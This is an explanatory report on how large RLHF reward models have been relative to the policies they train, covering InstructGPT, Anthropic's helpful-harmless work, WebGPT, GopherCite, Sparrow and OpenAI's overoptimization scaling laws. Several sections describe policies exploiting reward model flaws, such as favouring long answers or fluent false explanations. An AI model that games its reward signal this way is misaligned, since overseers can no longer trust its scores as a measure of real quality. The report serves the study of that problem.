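# How large developers have made their reward models relative to the policies they train

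## Reward models, policies and what their sizes measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgments of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score. The policy then trains to produce answers that score well. Both models are large neural networks, and a developer has to decide how large to make each.

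RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of what developers now do to a model after pretraining. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a unit test or a known answer instead of a learned model.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-step pipeline as applied to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. First, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a pretrained language model to imitate those responses. This supervised fine-tuning produces the starting policy. Second, labelers compare several responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the reward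 model on those comparisons. Third, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, that layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer replaces it with a small layer that outputs one number. A "7-billion-parameter reward model" is therefore almost entirely a 7-billion-parameter language model, and it starts with what that model learned in pretraining.

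The training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives each item a hidden strength and sets the chance that one item beats another at its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score r, that chance depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

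Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all the labeled pairs, which gives the pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the reward model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, the probability rises to about 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. With a 2-point lead, the probability is 88%. If the chosen response scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Adding 5 points to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the gap between the two scores. A raw score of 4 from one reward model therefore cannot be compared with a 4 from another.

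### Optimizing the policy

The policy does not usually train on the raw score alone. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability of that response under the policy in training, and π_ref(y|x) its probability under the reference, a frozen copy of the starting policy. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference. With β at 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.3 points. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference, or KL distance for short, and the subtracted term is the KL penalty. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that without some restraint like this, the policy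 can exploit flaws in the reward model and end up producing nonsense.

Most early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps four networks in memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them with their usual starting points, and *RPEG* (2026), a paper on training systems, still uses the same four.

| Network | Job | During PPO | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Trained | The supervised fine-tuned model |
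| Reference | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | A copy of the same model |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | Frozen | A language model trained on comparisons |
| Value model | Predicts, token by token, the reward to come | Trained | A copy of the reward model |

A larger reward model makes training the policy more expensive. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that if the policy, reference model, reward model and value model are all the same size, together they need close to four times the policy's memory. The networks being trained need additional memory for gradients. Since the value model often begins as a copy of the reward model, doubling the size of the reward model may double the size of the value model too. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly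 to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model. Several later algorithms have no value model, and Lambert lists the memory this saves among their advantages.

A developer can also optimize against a reward model without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL distance depends only on n. It is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, caution that KL distance is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much farther in KL distance for the same improvement. Within one method, it is a good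 measure of how far optimization has gone.

### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates people's judgment, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will exploit its errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Experimenters plot two rewards against KL distance. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward comes from a separate reference that stands in for true quality. Because human labels are expensive, this reference is often another, larger reward model. Both rewards rise at first, but the gold reward later flattens, peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimization is the stretch beyond the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) puts the boundary in the same place, where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.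 The two curves usually diverge well before the peak, but the policy keeps improving until the peak, though by less than its proxy reward suggests.

Suppose, for example, that the longer of the two responses labelers compared was nearly always better. The reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy learns to write longer responses. At some point the extra text stops helping, but the training data has no comparisons between answers that long, so the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen such overlong answers in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup.

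Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. A policy can overoptimize even on prompts that were not in its training data, because the error is in the reward score. Labelers also sometimes pick a response that only looks like what they wanted. A gold reward model trained on their choices makes the same mistake, so it cannot reveal this error.

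### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

When developers publish a figure for a reward model's quality, it is usually pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs kept out of training in which the model gives the higher score to the response that labelers preferred. Guessing would give 50%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes this procedure for RewardBench, the first public benchmark of reward models.

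A grader (any model whose output serves as the reward) cannot be expected to match human labels 100% of the time, because labelers disagree. The people who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally contentious, that rate would mean that each labeler sides with the majority on about 84% of pairs, since 0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726. A grader that always picked the majority's choice would then score 84% against one labeler's answers. If instead some pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, the ceiling would be about 73%. Real data should fall somewhere between. The calculation treats labelers as interchangeable, so a grader fitted to one person's tastes could exceed these ceilings. Still, an accuracy of 72% may be close to the best possible on noisy labels and poor on clean ones.

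Label noise depends on the task and on the rules for keeping a pair. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% human agreement for summarization. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, annotators with doctorates agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and cases still without a consensus were discarded. Discarding contested cases raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. Accuracies from two developers with private test sets are therefore hard to compare, even when both describe the same measure.

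Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two responses' scores, which affects how the policy learns. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that the score gaps were similar whether labelers agreed or disagreed about a pair. A policy trained on such scores is pushed about as strongly toward one side of a dispute as toward an answer labelers agree on.

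### What "size" can mean

Model size is usually measured by parameter count. One number is enough for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but send each token through only a few, so the computation per token depends on the active parameters, the ones used for that token. The total still matters for memory because every expert has to be loaded, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, has 284 billion parameters in total but only about 13 billion active, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).

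The size ratio is the reward model's parameter count divided by the policy's. For InstructGPT's largest policy it was 6 billion over 175 billion, or about 0.03. Mixture-of-experts models need two ratios, one using total parameters and one using active parameters. For example, if a dense 70-billion-parameter reward model scored a policy built like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the ratio would be 0.25 by total parameters but 5.4 by active parameters. If a developer discloses only one count for each model and doesn't say which kind it is, readers may not be able to tell which model is larger.

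The checkpoint a reward model starts from also matters, but the parameter count doesn't show which one was used. Chaudhari and colleagues treat size and initialization together as critical to a reward model's performance. Of two reward models with 70 billion parameters, one may start from a raw pretrained model and the other from a finished chat model. A developer may also train the reward model on public rankings, such as votes on Stack Overflow answers, before training it on the developer's own comparisons. This step helps small reward models most. If the reward model and the policy start from the same checkpoint, they share knowledge and probably some gaps in it, so the reward model may miss errors that the policy also can't recognize.

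Computation per verdict is a third kind of size. A scalar reward model processes the response once and outputs a number. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, sometimes after pages of reasoning, and every token takes another pass through the network. A grader with 13 billion active parameters that processes a 1,000-token response and then writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning does roughly as much arithmetic as the 70-billion-parameter reward model described earlier does to score the same response. Developers can also sample many verdicts and combine them. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a paper on DeepSeek's generative graders, a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 69.9 across four benchmarks with a single verdict, 71.0 with a vote over 32, and 72.8 when a second model guided the voting. Those are modest gains for 32 times the sampling, though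 the grader's parameter count stayed the same.

### Why the ratio might matter

A larger reward model may be harder for the policy to exploit. The policy gains from the reward model's mistakes, and it gains most where its responses have moved away from anything in the comparison data. A larger model starts with more knowledge from pretraining, so it is more likely to learn what makes an answer good and to rely less on shortcuts such as length. Gao and colleagues interpret their results this way, as a smooth gain in robustness with reward model size. But if labelers reward confident errors, a larger reward model may learn that preference more faithfully, and the extra parameters would not make the policy more honest.

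The other hypothesis is that a larger policy might exploit a given grader sooner. It can produce a wider range of responses, including odd ones that happen to score well, and it may learn more from each update. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, offer this as a possible explanation for runs in which their largest policy peaked first. But a larger policy also starts with better responses, so it has less to gain from gaming the score. Lambert lists bigger policies among the remedies for overoptimization, on the grounds that they can raise the reward while staying closer to their starting point. Gao and colleagues expected the larger of their two policies to overoptimize faster, but found that it did not.

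The ratio of reward model size to policy size helps predict overoptimization only if both sizes affect it. If only the reward model's size matters, a 6-billion-parameter reward model is about as safe to optimize against with a 175-billion-parameter policy as with a 1-billion-parameter one, and the useful figure in a disclosure is the reward model's absolute size. If larger policies find flaws sooner, a developer who scales up the policy but not the reward model takes on more risk with each generation.

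## 2020–2022: a 6-billion-parameter reward model at OpenAI and a 52-billion one at Anthropic

In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI paired each policy with a reward model of the same size. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. At each size, the policy, reward model and value model had the same parameter count. The policy and reward model also started from the same checkpoint, a language model fine-tuned to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts.

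To measure the effect of size, the team then trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Pairwise accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of the parameter count and by about 1.1 with each doubling of the data. Greater size also helped on news articles, which the reward models had never trained on. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers on 62.4% of pairs and the 6.7-billion one on 66.5%, almost the 66.9% rate at which labelers agreed with one another.

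The larger reward model still had some faults. When a labeler improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. Making the reward model the same size as the policy did not prevent overoptimization either. The team trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and at the highest levels the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

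A year later, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied RLHF to versions of GPT-3 that search the web and answer questions with references. They built systems at 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, each with a reward model of the same size. Extra size helped much less here. Each doubling of the reward model's parameters added roughly 0.4 points of accuracy, though the trend was noisy, while each doubling of the comparisons added 1.8. The final reward models were trained on only about 16,000 comparisons, which may be why adding data helped so much more than adding parameters.

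WebGPT relied mainly on best-of-n sampling. The largest system wrote 64 answers and kept the one its reward model scored highest, and people preferred the result to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Training the policy with PPO against the same reward model gave a smaller gain, with a 58% preference rate, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggested overoptimization as one likely reason, since both methods optimize against the same reward model and reinforcement learning seemed especially prone to the problem. So a 175-billion-parameter reward model, as large as its policy, could still be easy to overoptimize. For some measurements, the team used a second 175-billion-parameter reward model trained on separate comparisons. They found that it predicted human preference well only when no reinforcement learning was involved.

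DeepMind used a very small reward model in one 2022 system and a full-size one in another. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, which answers questions with quotations from web pages. Its 280-billion-parameter generator wrote up to 64 answers, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the same model family picked one, a size ratio of 0.025. On a set of short factual questions, raters found 80% of the picked answers plausible and properly supported, compared with 50% of the generator's first answers. DeepMind also tried generators with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters under the same reward model, and the largest generator did best. Even at 40 times the reward model's size, it showed no sign of exploiting the reward model's errors, though picking the best of 64 answers is mild optimization, with a KL distance of only about 3.2.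 On questions that need longer answers, a generator already trained with reinforcement learning produced fewer plausible answers as the number of candidates grew, a possible sign of trouble.

The other system was Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind built from its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). DeepMind built Sparrow's reward models from Chinchilla too. One kind predicted which response people would prefer, and the other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule, such as a ban on threats. To save memory, DeepMind froze the lower 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and trained only the top 16, so all the networks could share the frozen layers. Five networks then needed 64 + 5 × 16 = 144 layers in memory, instead of the 400 needed for separate copies.

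Sharing most of their weights made it practical for Sparrow's reward models to be as large as its policy, but it also meant that they shared any gaps in what those layers represented. DeepMind did not vary the size of the reward models, so Sparrow is evidence that reward models as large as the policy work, but it doesn't show whether smaller ones would have worked as well.

### InstructGPT: one reward model for three policies

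With InstructGPT, in early 2022, OpenAI stopped matching the reward model's size to the policy's. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to score all three. The ratio of reward model size to policy size was 4.6 for the smallest policy, 1 for the middle one and 0.034 for the largest. They also trained every policy with a 6-billion-parameter value model that started as a copy of the reward model. Keeping these sizes fixed saved compute and made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

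The final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, most of them for question answering, although the paper's main text gives the supervised fine-tuned model as the starting point. According to the appendix, OpenAI used the model fine-tuned on public datasets mostly for historical reasons, and starting from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model gave similar results.

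For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked four to nine responses, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each response could appear in as many as eight pairs. The team instead put all of a prompt's pairs into one training step, so the network had to process each response only once, and validation accuracy improved a lot. Even then, training for more than one pass quickly made the validation loss worse. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% had little effect. Because the reward model overfitted so quickly, it seems to have needed more comparisons rather than more parameters.

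OpenAI also trained reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could reach a lower validation loss, and so predict labelers' choices better, but their training was less stable, which caused problems in the next stage. PPO adjusts the policy according to whether a response's reward was higher or lower than the value model predicted. If the value model starts as a copy of a badly trained reward model, its predictions are poor and the policy gets a noisy signal.

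The other objection was cost. For the 175-billion-parameter policy, the four networks that PPO keeps in memory add up as follows, in billions of parameters:

| Network | With 6-billion reward and value models | With 175-billion reward and value models |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 | 175 |
| Reference | 175 | 175 |
| Reward model | 6 | 175 |
| Value model | 6 | 175 |
| Total | 362 | 700 |

The smaller pair cuts the total by 48%. It also cuts the combined size of the two networks that PPO trains, the policy and the value model, by a similar proportion, from 350 billion parameters to 181 billion.

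These amounts of compute are small compared with pretraining, though. Training the largest InstructGPT policy with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. Even if full-size reward and value models had doubled the compute for PPO, it would have been only about 3% of that used for pretraining. The extra compute probably mattered more during development, when a team repeats such a run many times with different settings.

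OpenAI also had some evidence that it lost little by using the smaller reward model. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and "led to equally strong PPO models." This half-sentence in an appendix is the paper's only finding on how reward model size affects the policy. The paper does not give the underlying scores, the measure of strength or the length of the policies' training.

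The comparison also seems to have changed two networks at once, since the reward model determined the value model's size and starting point. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could have been more accurate and still produced no better policy, because its value model was worse. Ouyang and colleagues report no run that combines a large reward model with a small value model, which would separate the two effects. Such a run would have needed 531 billion parameters in memory. The large reward model would have been frozen, so its instability in training would not have affected PPO. Their finding is good evidence that a small reward model was the practical choice with OpenAI's methods in 2022, but weak evidence that reward model quality had stopped mattering.

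#### How accurate it was

OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups to test whether its reward models had learned only the habits of particular labelers. It trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. Accuracy was 72.4% on labelers whose comparisons were in the training data and 69.6% on those left out.

| Measure | Rate |
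|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, labelers in its training data | 72.4 ± 0.4% |
| Reward model accuracy, group left out of training | 69.6 ± 0.9% |
| Agreement among the labelers who produced the training data | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| Agreement among a separate set of labelers hired for evaluation | 77.3 ± 1.3% |

The 69.6% and 77.3% figures are not comparable because they describe different groups, although the paper calls both "held-out". The 69.6% figure is for a fifth of the regular labelers, while the 77.3% figure is for people OpenAI hired separately, whose judgments were not used in training.

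The reward model predicted a labeler's choice 72.4% of the time, about as often as another labeler's choice would have (72.6%). The highest accuracy possible with these labelers was somewhere between 73% and 84%, so a larger reward model might have improved by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 10 points.

#### What the three policies show

People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, so a reward model one twenty-ninth the size of the policy was good enough to improve it. People also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but in this case the reward model was larger than the policy.

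This comparison doesn't test how the size ratio affects overoptimization, even though the reward model stayed the same while the policy grew more than a hundredfold. OpenAI trained each policy for the same 256,000 episodes (one prompt and one response each) with a KL penalty of β = 0.02, and the main human ratings were of the finished policies. To find where true quality peaked, OpenAI would have had to keep training and have people rate each policy at many points. The largest policy may have stopped well short of its peak or slightly past it. OpenAI returned to the question in October 2022, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from this setup as the gold reward.

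### Anthropic's reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which covered a far wider range of reward model sizes. Anthropic trained seven reward models, called preference models in the paper, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. The policies came in the same seven sizes, and Anthropic's main systems paired a 52-billion-parameter policy with a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

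Bai and colleagues write that, unlike them, OpenAI had not trained reward models larger than 6 billion parameters. The InstructGPT appendix shows that OpenAI had trained larger ones but decided not to use them. Anthropic's largest model was less than a third the size of OpenAI's, so matching the reward model to the policy's size required fewer parameters in total. Four 52-billion-parameter networks have 208 billion parameters together, well under InstructGPT's 362 billion, even though InstructGPT used a smaller reward model.

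Anthropic started each reward model from a pretrained language model, then trained it on rankings drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on its own comparisons. To produce these comparisons, crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response in conversations meant to test helpfulness, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke bad behavior. Most experiments used a fixed set of about 140,000 comparisons. Nearly all the responses came from 52-billion-parameter models, which matters for the results with small policies.

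#### Accuracy against size and data

On the helpfulness comparisons, a simple formula roughly fits the accuracy of the reward models:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, each doubling of the parameters adds about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the comparisons adds about 1. Going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, a factor of 4,000, adds only 5.8 points. Doubling the comparisons raises accuracy as much as making the reward model 4.4 times as large.

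These slopes also give a rough idea of what OpenAI gave up by choosing 6 billion parameters over 175 billion, a difference of 4.9 doublings. The last column below applies each study's slope to that difference. All gains are in percentage points.

| Study | Task | Gain per doubling of parameters | Gain per doubling of comparisons | Implied gain from 6 to 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
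| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 1.8 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Answers with web references | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful dialogue | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The estimate of 8.8 points is the least trustworthy, since the summarization study stopped at 13 billion parameters. When Anthropic trained reward models on the same summarization comparisons, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The steep average slope in OpenAI's study may partly reflect a similar jump, which would not happen again on the way to 175 billion. InstructGPT's prompts were also more like open-ended dialogue than like Reddit summaries. A gain of 2 or 3 points is the better guess, and it would fit OpenAI's impression that the small reward model was good enough.

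Larger reward models also learned helpfulness and harmlessness together more easily and depended less on the exact mix of the two in the training data, a benefit that overall accuracy does not capture. The two goals conflict, and a reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other. In one test, Anthropic gave the harmlessness examples ten times their usual weight in training, and the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion one.

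Reward models of all sizes were less accurate when both responses in a pair scored highly. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and the comparison data had few of them. As a policy trains, it produces more of these high-scoring responses.

### Training on half the comparisons, checking with the other half

Asking people to rate the policy throughout training would reveal overoptimization, but it is slow and expensive. As a cheaper check, Anthropic split its comparisons in half and trained a full range of reward models on each half. It then trained a policy against a reward model from the first half (the train model) and also scored the policy's responses with reward models from the second half (the test models), which had no influence on the policy. As long as both scores rose together, the improvement was probably real, but if the train score pulled ahead, the policy was probably exploiting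 errors specific to the train model.

The team ran two sets of policies, with all seven sizes in each:

- In the first set, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. The size ratio ranged from 1 for the largest policy to 4,000 for the smallest.
- In the second set, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, so the ratio was always 1.

All seven test models then scored every policy during training, which gave 49 combinations of policy and test model per set.

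Train and test scores agreed closely at first but eventually diverged in every case, even with a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Training was fairly robust up to about 150,000 samples, after which the train reward model rated the policy higher than the test reward model did.

Anthropic placed almost no other restraint on the policy. Its KL penalty coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. At a KL distance of 100, more than most runs reached, the penalty reduced the reward by only 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. Because the penalties differed so much, Anthropic's 150,000 samples and InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes can't be compared directly.

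#### Why small matched reward models did badly

The clearest evidence about reward model size comes from comparing the two sets of runs. The 13-million-parameter policy, for example, trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set and a 13-million-parameter one in the other. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model, even though the ratio of reward model size to policy size was 1, as it was in the largest pairing.

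Bai and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more robust, which fits the idea that small ones rely more on shortcuts. By the formula above, a 13-million-parameter reward model should be only about 6 points less accurate than a 52-billion one on ordinary pairs, but the gap became large when policies were optimized against them. Pairwise accuracy is an average over responses that people compared, while optimization pushes a policy toward the responses on which the reward model is wrong.

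Several features of the experiment make the effect hard to measure exactly. The small policies wrote responses unlike anything in the comparison data, which came from 52-billion-parameter models. Their training was also often unstable, and Anthropic had to cut some runs short. The 52-billion-parameter test model may have favored policies whose own reward model had the same size and pretraining, because the two models scored responses similarly. Anthropic also limited responses to 32 tokens, about two dozen words, so policies had little room to exploit a bias toward long answers, one of the most common flaws in reward models.

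A second result supports the conclusion. When Anthropic compared the scores that different test models gave to the whole range of policies, the larger test models showed a wider gap between weak and strong policies and were better at detecting that one policy had improved on another.

#### The effect of policy size

The first set of runs varied only the policy and held the reward model fixed, so it can help show whether larger policies exploit a reward model's flaws sooner. The policies' scores rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL distance. Larger policies started with higher scores but gained at about the same rate as smaller ones.

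Bai and colleagues explain the straight lines by comparing how KL distance and reward grow as the policy changes. KL distance is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals its starting point, and a smooth quantity near its minimum grows with the square of the change. Reward grows in proportion to the change, because nobody had yet optimized the starting policy for reward. Reward therefore rises with the square root of KL distance, so early in training, doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the KL distance.

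The parallel lines are mild evidence that a bigger policy does not exploit a given reward model faster, though they mainly describe early training, before the scores separated, and some of the small policies were unstable. Together, the two sets suggest that the reward model's absolute size mattered more than the ratio of its size to the policy's. Results went from good to poor as the reward model shrank with the ratio held at 1, but ratios from 1 to 4,000 gave similar curves when the reward model stayed at 52 billion parameters.

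In Anthropic's experiment, no policy was larger than its reward model, whereas InstructGPT's largest policy had 29 times as many parameters as its reward model. The claim that only absolute size matters would have to hold for policies larger than their reward models before anyone could use it to defend a small reward model for a very large policy.

#### Errors that both halves share

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the split-data check is not conclusive, because the train and test models may fail in correlated ways. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers comparing responses from the same language models, and the reward models had the same pretraining. If both reward models learned to favor confident prose, the policy could exploit this and both scores would keep rising. The check catches errors that arise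 from how the comparisons happened to be split. The point at which the curves separate is therefore a late estimate of when overoptimization begins.

One example shows what such a shared error could look like. Anthropic tested its reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work. One response admitted not knowing the answer and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent explanation with false details, including that a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes. The reward models strongly preferred the false explanation. Anthropic's researchers had written both responses themselves, so they were unlike the model-written text in the training data. Still, the crowdworkers who compared responses for that data rarely checked facts and often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A reward model of any size, trained on either half of the data, would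 learn the same preferences from comparisons like those.

To check the reward model's scores against people's preferences, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare snapshots of its final policies from different points in training. The policies improved, but by much less than the scores had predicted. The reward model's errors explained only part of the gap. The policy had also been trained to write one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas with the crowdworkers it took part in the whole conversation. When the researchers ran the reward model on those real conversations, its predictions came considerably closer to what people preferred.

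### Fresh comparisons every week

Bai and colleagues blamed the reward models' weakness at high scores on missing data. A policy that has trained for a while writes better responses than nearly anything in the original comparisons, and the reward model has to guess how they rank. Their remedy, which they call iterated online RLHF, is to let the policy produce the missing examples:

1. Train the best policy possible with the current reward model.
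2. Have crowdworkers talk to it and compare its responses.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Train a new policy against that reward model, and repeat.

Anthropic repeated this loop roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new helpfulness comparisons. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which would have made the new data less varied, so the team had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once, taken from different weeks and stages of training.

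The final reward model's accuracy was 74% on test pairs from the original language model, 70% on pairs in which one response was already the best of many samples, and 67% on pairs from the newly trained policies. The drop was a sign of progress, because accuracy fell as the responses became better and closer in quality.

The online policies beat those trained on the fixed data, but they also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, both trained for helpfulness only, that differed only in the data used to train their reward models. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 of the original comparisons, and the other on the same number drawn equally from the original data, best-of-n sampling and the weekly loop.

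Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the newer data. Neither the number of comparisons nor the training settings can explain the difference. Best-of-n data made up as large a share of the mixture as the weekly data, so the test can't separate their effects. But it shows that a developer can improve a reward model without making it larger, by keeping its comparisons close to what the policy currently writes. Published parameter counts don't reflect this. A 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on comparisons from the past week could conceivably be harder to exploit than a 52-billion-parameter one whose comparisons are a year old, but neither company tested that.

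## October 2022: the first scaling law for reward model overoptimization

By the middle of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen policies overoptimize a reward model, but nobody could predict where quality would peak. Tracking quality through a whole training run took too many human labels. In October 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the labelers with a model, whose judgments required only compute. They could then fit equations to the whole rise and fall in quality.

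### A model in place of the labelers

The experiment keeps InstructGPT's setting, including its GPT-3 base models and its supervised fine-tuning data. InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model plays the human and serves as the gold reward model. The procedure has four steps:

1. A policy writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scores both, and the response with the higher score counts as preferred.
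3. The researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on these labels. Of 100,000 labeled pairs, they use 90,000 for training and hold out 10,000 to test the proxy.
4. They optimize a policy against the proxy, by best-of-n sampling or PPO, and the gold model scores the policy's responses along the way.

The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers dropped two smaller ones that did little better than guessing. To make scores comparable, they shifted them so that the starting policy's average score is zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all runs because they found that the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. PPO still slowed the policy's drift, since the algorithm discourages large changes from one update to the next.

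One of the prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 of the policy's answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. It picked a sentence about a tornado from 100 answers, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

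### Two curves and their peaks

The equations use d, the square root of the KL distance between the optimized policy and its starting point. The square root is the natural scale for best-of-n sampling. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of n random draws beats the average by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of log n. The KL distance of best-of-n is close to log n, so choosing with a perfect grader would improve quality roughly in proportion to d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* bases its theory on this reasoning.

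With an imperfect proxy, the gold reward R falls below that straight line. Gao and colleagues found that these two forms fit:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural. In both forms, α measures how much true quality rises per unit of d, and β measures how fast that gain shrinks as optimization continues. The values of α and β differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is usually written with the same letter.

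The peak lies where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. Setting this to zero gives

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so log d = α/β − 1 and

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

One figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.

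The coefficients in the next table are invented to show what a smaller β does. In each pair of rows, α stays at 1 and β falls by a quarter.

| Method | β (invented) | d at the peak | KL distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
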